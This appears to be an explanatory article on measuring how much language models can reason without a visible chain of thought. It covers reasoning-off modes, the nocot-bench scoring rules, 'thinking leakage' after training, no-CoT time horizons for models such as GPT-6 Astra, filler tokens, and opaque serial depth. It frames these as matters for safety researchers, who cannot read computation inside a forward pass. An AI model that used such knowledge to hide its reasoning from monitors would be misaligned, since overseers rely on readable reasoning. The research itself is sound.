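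Inspect drops the rejected settings and logs a warning, but other software may not. When LLM-Rosetta tested models through a gateway called Argo, OpenAI's o-series models accepted a temperature setting and ignored it, instead of rejecting it as documented. The log of such a run could show a temperature of zero that had no effect.

### Checking the answers

A model may still reason when the evaluator requests no reasoning, so the next step is to check how many reasoning tokens it used, which many providers report for each answer. Preet and colleagues checked these counts and found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off.

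They therefore measured the gain from reasoning only in models whose logs recorded zero reasoning tokens in the off condition. On their multiple-choice tests, reasoning added 12.74 points to GPT-5.4's score and 2.10 points to Claude Sonnet 4's. If they had included GPT-5, its gain would probably have looked too small, because it still did some reasoning in the off condition.

Token counts can also show that a model isn't reasoning when its documentation suggests that it must be. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists effort levels from "low" to "max" but no "none", and UK AISI describes the model as always reasoning. Yet *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* combined low effort with a suitable system prompt and recorded zero reasoning tokens on all of about 71,000 answers. Subramani also recorded zero on all 540 answers from the same model. An instruction can therefore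 stop the model from reasoning even though no setting turns reasoning off.

Subramani gives three reasons to believe that GPT-6 Astra wasn't using a chain of thought. The provider reported zero reasoning tokens, the output contained no reasoning, and the model sometimes got the hardest questions wrong. The first two are stronger together, because a model can reason in its ordinary answer, where the text doesn't count as reasoning tokens, or in a hidden block that the user never sees. The third is weaker, because models also get hard questions wrong when they do reason.

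All of these checks concern written reasoning, not computation inside the network, and the evaluator depends on the provider to count the tokens correctly.

### How nocot-bench measures unaided reasoning

*nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026), released in September, turns these precautions into fixed rules. It gives each of 284 models a single score, the No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI), for how much it can work out without writing out its reasoning. The index uses 20 sets of questions, including arithmetic, sudoku, shortest paths and keeping track of a changing order. Another five sets test obscure facts and don't count toward the index.

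In one of the tasks described in *The NCRI domains*, the model receives a starting number and a list of steps, and must give the final number. The easiest questions have two or three steps, such as "Start with 20, halve it, halve it again". The hardest have 12, many of which depend on whether the current number is even or larger than 10. Each prompt includes at least one worked example of the required format and tells the model to answer immediately. The prompt for another task warns that working through the steps counts as a failure even if the answer is right.

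The questions fall into 76 groups by difficulty, called rungs. Nanda models the chance of a correct answer with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that places test-takers and questions on the same scale:

P(correct on rung t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) × sigmoid(θ − b_t)

Here θ is the model's ability, b_t is the difficulty of the rung, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The chance floor, c_t, is the score a model would get by always giving the rung's most common answer, and including it keeps lucky guesses from being mistaken for ability.

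The easiest rung of the number task has a b of 0.34 and a floor of 0.143, so a model with θ = 0 should get about 50% right. The hardest rung that every model takes has a b of 4.83 and a floor of 0.286. The same model should get 29% right on that rung, almost all of it by guessing, and a model with θ = 4.83 should get 64%.

The published index rescales the ability:

NCRI = 100 + (10 / ln 2) × θ

An increase of ten points doubles the odds that a model solves a question on any rung, not counting guesses. A score of 100 matches the average difficulty of the 64 rungs that set the scale. The other 12 rungs are harder, and only the top 35 models took them. Nanda tested 24 candidates for these harder rungs and kept those on which at least two models scored significantly above the floor. The difficulties then stay fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

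The Rasch model assumes that one number describes a language model's ability on every kind of task, but some of the fitted difficulties suggest this is only roughly true. In the arithmetic task, expressions with 8 to 12 operations have a difficulty of 3.68, while those with 16 and 26 operations are easier, at 2.84 and 3.21. These levels have only 12 to 20 questions each, so the reversal may be due to chance. Or the top models, the only ones tested on the longer expressions, may be better at arithmetic than their overall ability implies.

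Four rules determine how an answer counts:

1. Three tests, called witnesses, certify an answer as free of reasoning. If the provider reports no count of reasoning tokens, nocot-bench treats the answer as unchecked, not as clean.
2. An answer that involved reasoning is wrong, even if it is correct.
3. Connection failures, cut-off responses, empty responses and questions never sent are missing data, not wrong answers.
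4. Evaluators should report a range. The floor counts invalid answers as wrong, and the ceiling leaves them out. An evaluator who reports a single number should give the floor.

Some older answers in the collection haven't been through the first check because they predate the witnesses. The third rule is the opposite of the one Epoch AI adopted to expose faulty hosts, because Nanda wants to keep server errors out of a model's score. The second and third rules can conflict when a model starts to reason and hits the output limit, and the score then depends on which rule takes precedence.

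### Ability or obedience?

Counting reasoned answers as wrong prevents a model from getting credit for reasoning on a test meant to exclude it. If the evaluator dropped those answers instead, a model could raise its score by reasoning on the hard questions and answering only the easy ones directly. But counting them as wrong also penalizes a model that wrote out its working when it could have answered directly.

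The penalty could be large. Lei and colleagues strictly instructed six models to answer directly, with reasoning off or at its minimum. On open-ended maths problems, a judge model still found an explicit step of reasoning in 62% of the answers. Nocot-bench's rule would mark all of these answers wrong, so the average score could not exceed 38%, however much the models could work out in one pass.

The instruction seems to have little direct effect on accuracy. When Lei and colleagues made the instruction stricter, accuracy on yes/no questions stayed at about 85%, but accuracy on open-ended problems fell by about 15 points in the five models that allow reasoning to be fully disabled. This suggests the models lost points because they wrote less working, not because the instruction confused them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because yes/no questions need less working to begin with and a guess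 is right about half the time.

Nanda proposes changing how evaluators ask models not to reason while keeping the scoring the same. Evaluators would first try different settings and prompts on each model to find a combination that stops it from reasoning. This should reduce the penalty for reasoning when told not to, but it may not remove it for models that always reason. Subramani suspects it might be hard to get Claude models not to reason at all.

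Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without reasoning and 20 incorrectly, and reasons on the remaining 20. Counting those 20 as wrong gives a floor of 60%. Excluding them gives a ceiling of 60 out of 80, or 75%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. If it reasoned on them because they were hard, 75% is too high. If it would have answered all 20 correctly without reasoning, its true accuracy is 80%, which is above the ceiling.

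The floor measures how often a model that is told to answer without written reasoning does so correctly, so it depends on both ability and compliance with the instruction. When the floor and ceiling are close, compliance has had little effect on the score. When they are far apart, a low floor doesn't show that the model can't solve the problems in one pass.

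## Does a model in reasoning-off mode really stop reasoning?

With reasoning off, a hybrid model usually still reasons, at least on hard maths problems. It skips the separate reasoning block but often works through the problem in the answer itself, sometimes for thousands of tokens. Further training in this mode can make the answers longer and more accurate. Much of that improvement seems to come from reasoning the model could already do with reasoning on.

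### How one model learns two modes

Developers may first teach a model to reason and later teach it to skip reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the later stage Thinking Mode Fusion. The developers took a model that could already reason and trained it on a mix of chains of thought and the empty-block examples from the previous section. Afterwards the model could also answer from an unfinished chain of thought, which they had not trained it to do.

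The two modes share all their weights and differ only in a few prompt tokens. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how those tokens, which form an empty reasoning block when reasoning is off, affect three Qwen3 models. Later tokens can get information from the block only through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that read from earlier positions. The models have 448 to 1,152 heads each, but only five to seven heads per model gave the block at least 10% of their attention.

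The researchers then stopped the 5% of heads that attended most to the block from reading it. The model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer, moved 66–88% of the way from their reasoning-off values to their reasoning-on values. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved the activations 4% or less on average. A small group of heads is therefore mostly responsible for keeping the model in reasoning-off mode, and the ability to reason is still in the weights.

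Training on reasoning examples can also change how a model answers with reasoning off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, trained copies of one base model either on direct answers only or on both direct answers and reasoning, which produced a hybrid model. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the direct-answer model averaged 430 tokens and scored 53.1%. The hybrid averaged 2,971 tokens with reasoning off and scored 77.4%. Its answers contained 64,622 reflection words, such as "wait" and "hmm", while the direct-answer model's contained none. But the effect varies a lot between tests. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder American school competition, the hybrid averaged only 854 tokens with reasoning off and used one reflection word.

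### How much working is left

A model can do well with an empty reasoning block even if it has no reasoning-off mode. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the fake finished thought described in the previous section. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did about as well as with normal reasoning and used less than a third of the tokens. On maths and coding it did worse with a single attempt, but caught up when a question counted as solved if any of many attempts was right.

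Ma and colleagues conclude that high performance does not necessarily require the thinking process. However, the model still wrote out a solution after the fake thought, so their results show that it can sometimes perform well without a long search for a solution, but not that it can do so without written working. On the coding benchmark, the fake thought hardly shortened the output.

They also found that the fake thought beat normal reasoning when both had the same small token budget. With 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on one maths competition, compared with 28.9% for normal reasoning. Responses cut off by the token limit can produce such a gap. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% on GSM8K with reasoning off and 18.0% with it on when the limit was 256 tokens. With reasoning on, 98.6% of the responses hit that limit. The two modes drew level at 2,048 tokens.

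Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no reasoning mode. The table gives accuracy and average output length in tokens:

| | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8% (4,384) | 82.9% (958) | 59.9% (703) |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% (11,395) | 24.0% (4,062) | 6.7% (1,729) |
| GPQA | 59.1% (7,451) | 47.9% (1,365) | 30.2% (775) |

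An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, so nearly all of the 4,062 tokens must be something else. Turning reasoning off cut the output on AIME by about two thirds, but it cut reflection words far more, from 12,184 to 184. Most of the expressions of doubt and self-checking disappeared, while a good part of the working remained. A judge model found reasoning in 92–100% of the reasoning-off answers from three sizes of Qwen3.

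The model may produce some of this working because the prompt asks for it. The AIME prompt that Wang and colleagues print as an example tells the model to reason step by step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was almost certainly working through the problems too, since it averaged 1,729 tokens on AIME, but they treat it as a model that doesn't reason because it used no reflection words.

Models also write out working when nobody asks for it. Lei and colleagues disabled reasoning mode in DeepSeek-V4-Flash without adding any instruction about how to answer, and their judge model found an explicit reasoning step in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across the six models they tested, such steps were least common on yes/no questions. When the researchers rewrote the same questions to include possible answers, the models were more likely to give only an answer. With reasoning mode off, models therefore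 probably write out less working on multiple-choice tests than on open-ended problems.

Some models that developers market as non-reasoning behave the same way. Marie (2026), in *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, found that several recent "Instruct" models write thousands of tokens of hesitations and partial attempts on AIME problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, report that the hybrid release of Qwen3-4B scored 23.3% on AIME 2024 with reasoning off and 68.0% with it on. The later Instruct release, which has no reasoning mode, scored 63.3% and averaged 9,932 tokens.

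Length alone doesn't explain the 40-point difference between the two "non-reasoning" scores, because the hybrid averaged even more tokens (12,506) with reasoning off. The group's earlier paper gives 5,022 tokens for the same model and test. Average length evidently depends on the set-up too, and a few answers that repeat until they reach a high token limit can inflate it.

### What further training changes

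Researchers often train hybrid models further with reasoning off, hoping to make the cheaper mode more accurate. Zhu and colleagues did this to Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The model answered each maths problem five times, and the training made correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while the average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and the average number of reflection words in it rose from 1.3 to 13. Before this training, the model scored 74% with reasoning on.

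The model may have learned better ways to solve problems, or it may have begun to use its existing reasoning in the mode meant to exclude it. Researchers call the second possibility thinking leakage. Longer answers and more reflection words suggest leakage but can't show that it caused the gain in accuracy. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal state and measure how its accuracy changes.

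In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B with reasoning off. They trained each model in three ways: reinforcement learning, imitation of written reasoning, and self-distillation, in which the model learned to match the predictions of a copy of itself that could see a worked solution. They tested the models on 120 competition problems, with 16 answers to each.

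They first recorded the original model's activations at layer 20 while it wrote answers in each mode. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

v = average with reasoning on − average with reasoning off

On this scale, the original model is at 0 with reasoning off and at 1 with it on. As training raised the accuracy of reasoning-off answers, it generally also moved the model's activations towards 1. This could have been a side effect of giving better answers, so Liu and Honavar also measured movement towards the activations for the tidy solution that the model writes after its reasoning block. They found almost none.

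Liu and Honavar then steered the original model by adding a multiple of v to its activations at every token it wrote with reasoning off, without changing any weights. At the best strength, steering produced 92–110% of the accuracy gain from the best further training and closed about 70% of the gap between reasoning off and reasoning on. Adding the direction towards the tidy solution instead gave no comparable gain.

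Steering shows that moving along v can raise accuracy, but training might have raised it by another route. So Liu and Honavar also measured how far each trained model had moved along v and subtracted that amount as it wrote, which they call counter-steering. The share of the gain that disappears is the leakage ratio:

leakage ratio = (trained − counter-steered) / (trained − original)

where each term is an accuracy with reasoning off. Suppose a model scores 20% before training, 45% after it and 32% with counter-steering. It has lost 13 of the 25 points it gained, so the ratio is 52%.

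Across nine trained checkpoints (saved versions of the models), the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%. It was about half for reinforcement learning and about 60% for imitation, and was highest for a self-distilled Qwen3-8B. Most of the accuracy loss from counter-steering remained among answers that ended normally, and steering in a random direction had almost no effect. This suggests that counter-steering did not lower accuracy only by damaging the model, although it did make answers more repetitive. In two other checkpoints, training had lowered accuracy and moved the model away from reasoning-on mode, and reversing that movement raised accuracy.

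Liu and Honavar examined 15 checkpoints and calculated the range from the nine that had both improved and moved towards reasoning-on mode. The range therefore describes training runs in which leakage was already likely, and can't be applied to every gain with reasoning off.

### A second test, with a different result for one direction

Zhu and colleagues exchanged activations between the trained and original versions of Qwen3-8B. As the trained model wrote an answer, the original model processed the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations with the original's in a subspace of eight dimensions out of about 4,000. They chose this subspace by running the original model on the same text with reasoning mode on and off and finding where the activations differed most.

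In a fresh set of answers, the original model scored 18.9% and the trained model scored 41.1%. With the replacement, the trained model's score fell to 24.4%, a loss of 75% of its gain. Replacing eight random dimensions had no clear effect, and replacing the eight in which activations vary most removed 22% of the gain. Giving the original model the trained model's values instead produced half of the gain. Each score comes from only 180 answers, so these percentages are approximate.

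Replacing just one direction removed only 22% of the gain, compared with the 42–79% that Liu and Honavar removed with one direction. The two directions were computed differently. Liu and Honavar compared the activations for different texts, one written in each mode, so their direction also reflects differences in what the model wrote. Zhu and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the mode. The measured share of leakage depends on choices like this, so neither 75% nor any figure in the 42–79% range is a definitive measure of the leakage in a model.

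In another experiment, which doesn't require choosing a direction, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the changes that training had made to the weights. At three times the original change, accuracy with reasoning off reached 72%, just below the original model's 74% with reasoning on, and no multiple they tried raised it above 74%. About half the answers contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the model had not opened one. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 reasoning-off answers. In the scaled models, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it comes with reasoning on.

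This training moved the model towards reasoning, even though the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Zhu and colleagues found that correct answers looked slightly more like reasoning-on text than wrong answers to the same question did, so rewarding correct answers also rewards that style a little. In a trial of a single training step, the model moved towards reasoning, but not when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the answers to each question.

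Self-distillation can cause leakage more directly, because the copy that acts as teacher can have its reasoning switched on. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, varied the teacher's mode and whether it saw the worked solution. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on three maths competitions with reasoning off:

| Teacher | Solution shown | No solution shown |
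|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Reasoning off | 19.5% | 20.4% |

The model scored 19.3% before training, so it improved substantially only when the teacher was in reasoning-on mode, and the solution didn't help. Across the Qwen3 models tested, students of reasoning teachers wrote answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, and up to 69.9% of the answers contained a stray closing marker. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also found that gains depended more on the teacher's mode than on the solution, and called this pattern "reasoning arbitrage".

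### Is it a new ability?

The same facts can also be interpreted more favourably. Liu and Honavar cite earlier work by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues, who saw a related effect in Qwen3-4B and concluded that training had unlocked latent reasoning ability. Under both interpretations, the model already had the ability. They differ on whether making it available with reasoning off counts as an improvement. Liu and Honavar argue that this alone doesn't improve a hybrid model, because users can already turn reasoning on.

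This seems right for a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes models more capable. A user who pays by the token may still find the training useful, because it gave Qwen3-8B an option between its two original modes, with 43% accuracy using 7,200 tokens. Liu and Honavar accept that training may make existing reasoning more concise, and they suggest testing this by comparing the trained model with the original model's reasoning-on mode at a range of token budgets.

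If training improves general problem-solving ability, scores should also rise with reasoning on. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on written solutions, its average score rose from 19.3% to 50.0% with reasoning off but stayed at about 63% with reasoning on. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) likewise found that gains from training Qwen3-4B with reasoning off did not consistently carry over when reasoning was on. These results are consistent with leakage but don't prove it, because a model could also learn something that helps only in shorter answers.

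Leakage may not account for the whole gain either. In the checkpoints that Liu and Honavar analysed, 21–58% of the improvement remained after counter-steering. They warn against treating this remainder as new ability, since steering along a single direction may miss some of the leakage. Zhu and colleagues also steered the original model until it used about as many reflection words as the trained one. It scored 29%, compared with the trained model's 43%, so training did more than add reflection words.

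These interventions were tested on models of at most 8 billion parameters doing competition maths, where written working helps a great deal. They also require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. We therefore don't know how much leakage contributes to the reasoning-off scores of the leading commercial models.

### Attempts to keep the modes apart

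One remedy is to limit the length of reasoning-off answers during training. This is most clearly needed for models that learn to choose their own mode and get a larger reward for being right without reasoning, because they can get that reward by leaving the reasoning block empty and reasoning in the answer. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such model on AIME 2024. Its supposedly non-reasoning answers averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its reasoning answers.

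*AdaptThink* (2025) used the same length limit for every question. Gan and colleagues point out that a chain of thought for an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one, so no single limit separates the two. They set a limit for each question, at twice the average length of the solution that the model writes after its reasoning block. Longer answers lost reward even if they were correct. Hidden reasoning then appeared in fewer than 10% of non-reasoning answers on every benchmark. The limit prevents long deliberation, but the model still has room to work through a problem in its answer.

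Better training also reduces reasoning in reasoning-off mode. Wang and colleagues got shorter reasoning-off answers by using more examples, taking the reasoning examples and direct-answer examples from different questions, raising the share of direct answers, and teaching reasoning before mixing the two modes. On MATH500, their full training method cut the average reasoning-off answer from 1,085 to 585 tokens and the count of "wait" and similar words from 5,917 to 522.

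In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues argue that data alone can't fully separate the modes while both use the same feed-forward weights, which process each token after the attention heads have gathered information from earlier ones. They gave each layer two sets of feed-forward weights, called experts, and used the on/off flag in the prompt to select one set for the whole response. Both modes still shared the attention weights.

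With reasoning off, a Qwen3-4B model with separate experts averaged 4,101 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 8,665 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. It also used fewer reflection words (0.35 per answer against 6.01) and was more accurate (44.7% against 35.3%), but it still wrote thousands of tokens for a three-digit answer. On GPQA, a Qwen2.5-7B model with separate experts wrote longer answers than its ordinary counterpart, 3,857 tokens against 2,910.

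### What a "non-reasoning" score can mean

A published "non-reasoning" score may come from a model that gave only an answer, one that wrote its working outside a reasoning block, or one trained to reason at length in ordinary text. The label doesn't distinguish these cases, and the two Qwen3-4B releases show that scores under the same label can differ by 40 points.

Token counts help show whether a model reasoned, and Marie argues that accuracy comparisons on such problems mislead without them. If answers to AIME problems average 4,000 tokens, the score measures what the model can do with written reasoning, whatever mode it was in. Short answers are harder to judge because a single equation can contain the step that matters, so a person or a judge model has to read them.

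Comparisons between versions of a model need the same care. Zhu and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B's rise from 17% to 43% came with answers more than two and a half times as long, so the rise is not good evidence of a large advance in direct answering. A customer can still use the 43% figure to decide whether the model is worth its cost, but a safety researcher can't use it to determine how much the model can work out without writing anything down.

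## What does a score without chain of thought tell us?

If a model hasn't memorised the answers, its score without chain of thought shows that it can solve at least that share of the problems without writing out any working. Researchers usually take the score as a measure of what the model can work out in one forward pass, which matters to safety researchers because nobody can read the work a model does inside a pass. That interpretation is only partly right, because the amount of computation in one pass depends on the prompt and the model's design, and a model trained to reason first may score below its ability when it has to answer at once.

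### Converting accuracy into minutes

A score of 45% says little to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions are. Researchers therefore also report a no-CoT time horizon, which is the human solving time of the tasks that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. They estimate how long people need for each question and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the questions get longer:

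P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the human solving time, h is the horizon and s sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. The chance is 50% when t equals h. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this kind of measurement for models that are free to reason.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy maths competition problems, and the models had to give a number immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them. When the prompt contained five copies of each problem, it solved 51%, including about half of those that would take a typical qualifier for the AIME competition three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times.

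A high score without chain of thought on a public benchmark can reflect memory more than one-pass reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of the problems from several public sets without chain of thought, and its success rate did not depend on their difficulty, probably because it had memorised many of the answers. Greenblatt therefore had to build a new set of problems, on which the success rate fell smoothly as problems got harder.

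*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., June 2026) extended the method to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Some human completion times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

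To check the result without relying on how long people take, Ward and colleagues also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. The doubling time was 437 days, compared with 182 days for METR's horizon, which covers models that can reason in writing. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

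### GPT-6 Astra's results

At the earlier rate, the horizon would have reached about seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, the follow-up *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with no reasoning tokens logged. These are some of the general capability tasks:

| Accuracy without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64% | 89% |
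| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The two models were tested under different conditions. The GPT-5.5 figures come from the earlier study, where it ran with the old system prompt and reasoning effort set to "none", and gave eight answers per question. Astra ran at "low" effort, gave one answer per question, and had a new system prompt that put it in "immediate-recall mode". The new prompt may account for some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 28% to 92%.

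The GPQA result also needs care, because the questions have been public for years. The researchers could not fit a usable horizon to it, as one would expect if Astra's success hardly depended on how long people need. Greenblatt took that pattern as a sign of memorised answers, but the evidence here is weak because Astra got only about 20 of the 188 questions wrong, too few to show a clear trend. The competition maths problems are better evidence of reasoning, because they appear to come from Greenblatt's set, which is not freely available.

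### Why Astra's horizon is ill-defined

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the set contains few long tasks. With so few failures on long tasks, the data hardly determine where the curve crosses 50%. For the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the best fit gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the set. With the fitted slope of 0.276, the formula above predicts that, without chain of thought, Astra would solve about 52% of two-hour tasks and, implausibly, 27% of 96-hour tasks.

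To correct for this, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Taken at face value, that is still a large jump from GPT-5.5's three minutes, equal to about 2.7 years of progress at the earlier rate. But GPT-5.5's interval runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

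A reader objected in the comments that the fitted curve does not predict these zeros, and asked what other evidence supported the assumption. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right. They also pointed out that Astra already does badly on some short tasks, such as KenKen and sudoku, so a fuller set would probably include long tasks that it fails completely. With just three such benchmarks, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, the median estimate would be an hour. They accept that the lack of long tasks is a big limitation.

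The reply makes it plausible that Astra would score zero on some long benchmarks, but not that it would do so on every benchmark from two hours up. The estimate also depends heavily on how many failed benchmarks the researchers add. When the hypothetical tasks start at two hours, refitting the curve to thousands of resampled versions of the data gives these medians:

| Failed benchmarks added | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
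|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median horizon | 7.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 39 min | 21 min | 16 min |

The researchers chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered. They also estimated the horizon without those benchmarks and got 9.2 minutes. This is probably too low, because it excludes the tasks that Astra does best.

Longer tasks would help, but they might not produce a single meaningful number. Astra's median horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen, 1.5 minutes on sudoku, 5.7 minutes on ARC-AGI-2 and 24 minutes on competition maths. The follow-up cites UK AISI's estimate of 30 minutes, which is for maths alone and is close to Astra's 24 minutes. Astra's success evidently depends on the kind of task at least as much as on its length, so a combined horizon mostly reflects which tasks the evaluators included. The length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is steadier, at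 60 seconds without the hypothetical benchmarks and 90 seconds with them, because the set has plenty of tasks that short.

### What filler tokens add

A model can have more than one no-CoT score on the same set of questions. The researchers added filler tokens after each problem, counting up from 1. A count to 500 raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths from 77.1% to 89.5%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% interval 10.0 to 14.6). A count to 10 added 2.1 points and a count to 100 added 9.5, while a count to 1,000 did no better than a count to 500. On GPQA Diamond, 500 tokens added 3.7 points. Astra wrote no working in any of these tests, so both 77.1% and 89.5% are no-CoT scores.

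*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Claude 3 Opus was the first model for which Greenblatt could measure a benefit. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, the same gain as from repeating the problem. Filler made of dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting. In the models that benefited, repeating the problem lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

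Brauer and colleagues found good evidence in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, that filler gives the network more room to compute. Attention carried information about the question into the filler and from there to the answer. When they replaced the internal results stored at one question's filler positions with those from another question, the model's answers swapped accordingly. The filler positions must therefore have held work on the particular question.

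In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that this is not the whole explanation. They tested 13 models with up to 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi and lists of animals, and saw gains of up to 13 points. For Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had ten. Without examples, some of the benefit remained even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to earlier tokens. Those positions could not have been processing the question, so the researchers suspect that the extra tokens changed how the model distributes its attention.

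The two groups studied different models and tasks, so both may be right. If filler raises a model's score, the model can do better without a chain of thought than its ordinary score suggests, but extra computation may not account for all of the increase.

### How much computation is in one pass?

Filler adds positions at which the network can work in parallel. A network can also do more steps in sequence before it produces a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI built part of Astra as a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth. In this design, a token goes through the same block of layers several times, and the block's output becomes its next input. The model writes nothing between loops. Because every loop uses the same weights, looping adds sequential steps without adding weights.

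OpenAI hasn't published how many loops Astra uses. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this statement that the number is three or four.

Such designs are easier to compare by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that passes through no readable step, such as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this measure to calculate the step limit for Gemma 3. They count operations because researchers disagree about what makes up a layer. For example, adding eight numbers two at a time takes three steps, with four additions done at once in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

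Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed its own version of the measure, which also appears in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. For a standard transformer it comes to roughly

depth = L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ T + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network holds for each token, and T is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. Take an invented model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. If the model runs all its layers twice, its depth doubles to 10,320, the same as that of an ordinary model with 120 layers.

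According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. But depth is a poor guide to how well a model uses its sequential steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it contains long chains of very small computations, and Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the measure.

The result also depends on which steps count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma refines many tokens over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that it is 1.1 times as deep as the matching Gemma 4 model if people can read the text at each step, and 28.6 times as deep if they can't.

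Greater depth might explain Astra's results. The essay on its architecture cites an estimate, from experiments with open models, that having 1.3 times as many layers is associated with double the no-CoT horizon. If loops worked as well as extra layers, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, which is close to the rise from 3 to 19 minutes. However, those experiments had several confounds, Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5, and according to the essay, loops probably help less than new layers. Training could also explain much of the improvement.

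The number of loops can change after training. Researchers ran Huginn, an experimental looped model, with up to 64 loops, although most of its training used fewer. Greenblatt, whom the essay quotes, pointed out that OpenAI's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops that is currently set low. If so, changing the dial could give the same weights a different no-CoT score with the same prompt. An evaluator would then need to know the loop count to say what "one pass" meant in the test.

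### Do forced short answers understate reasoning models?

A score without chain of thought may also understate how much a model can do before it answers, because the test is unfamiliar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models are "trained to think before they answer", so a test that requires an immediate answer goes against their training. Ward and colleagues accept that this could lower their estimates and describe their results as a lower bound on what models can work out without written reasoning.

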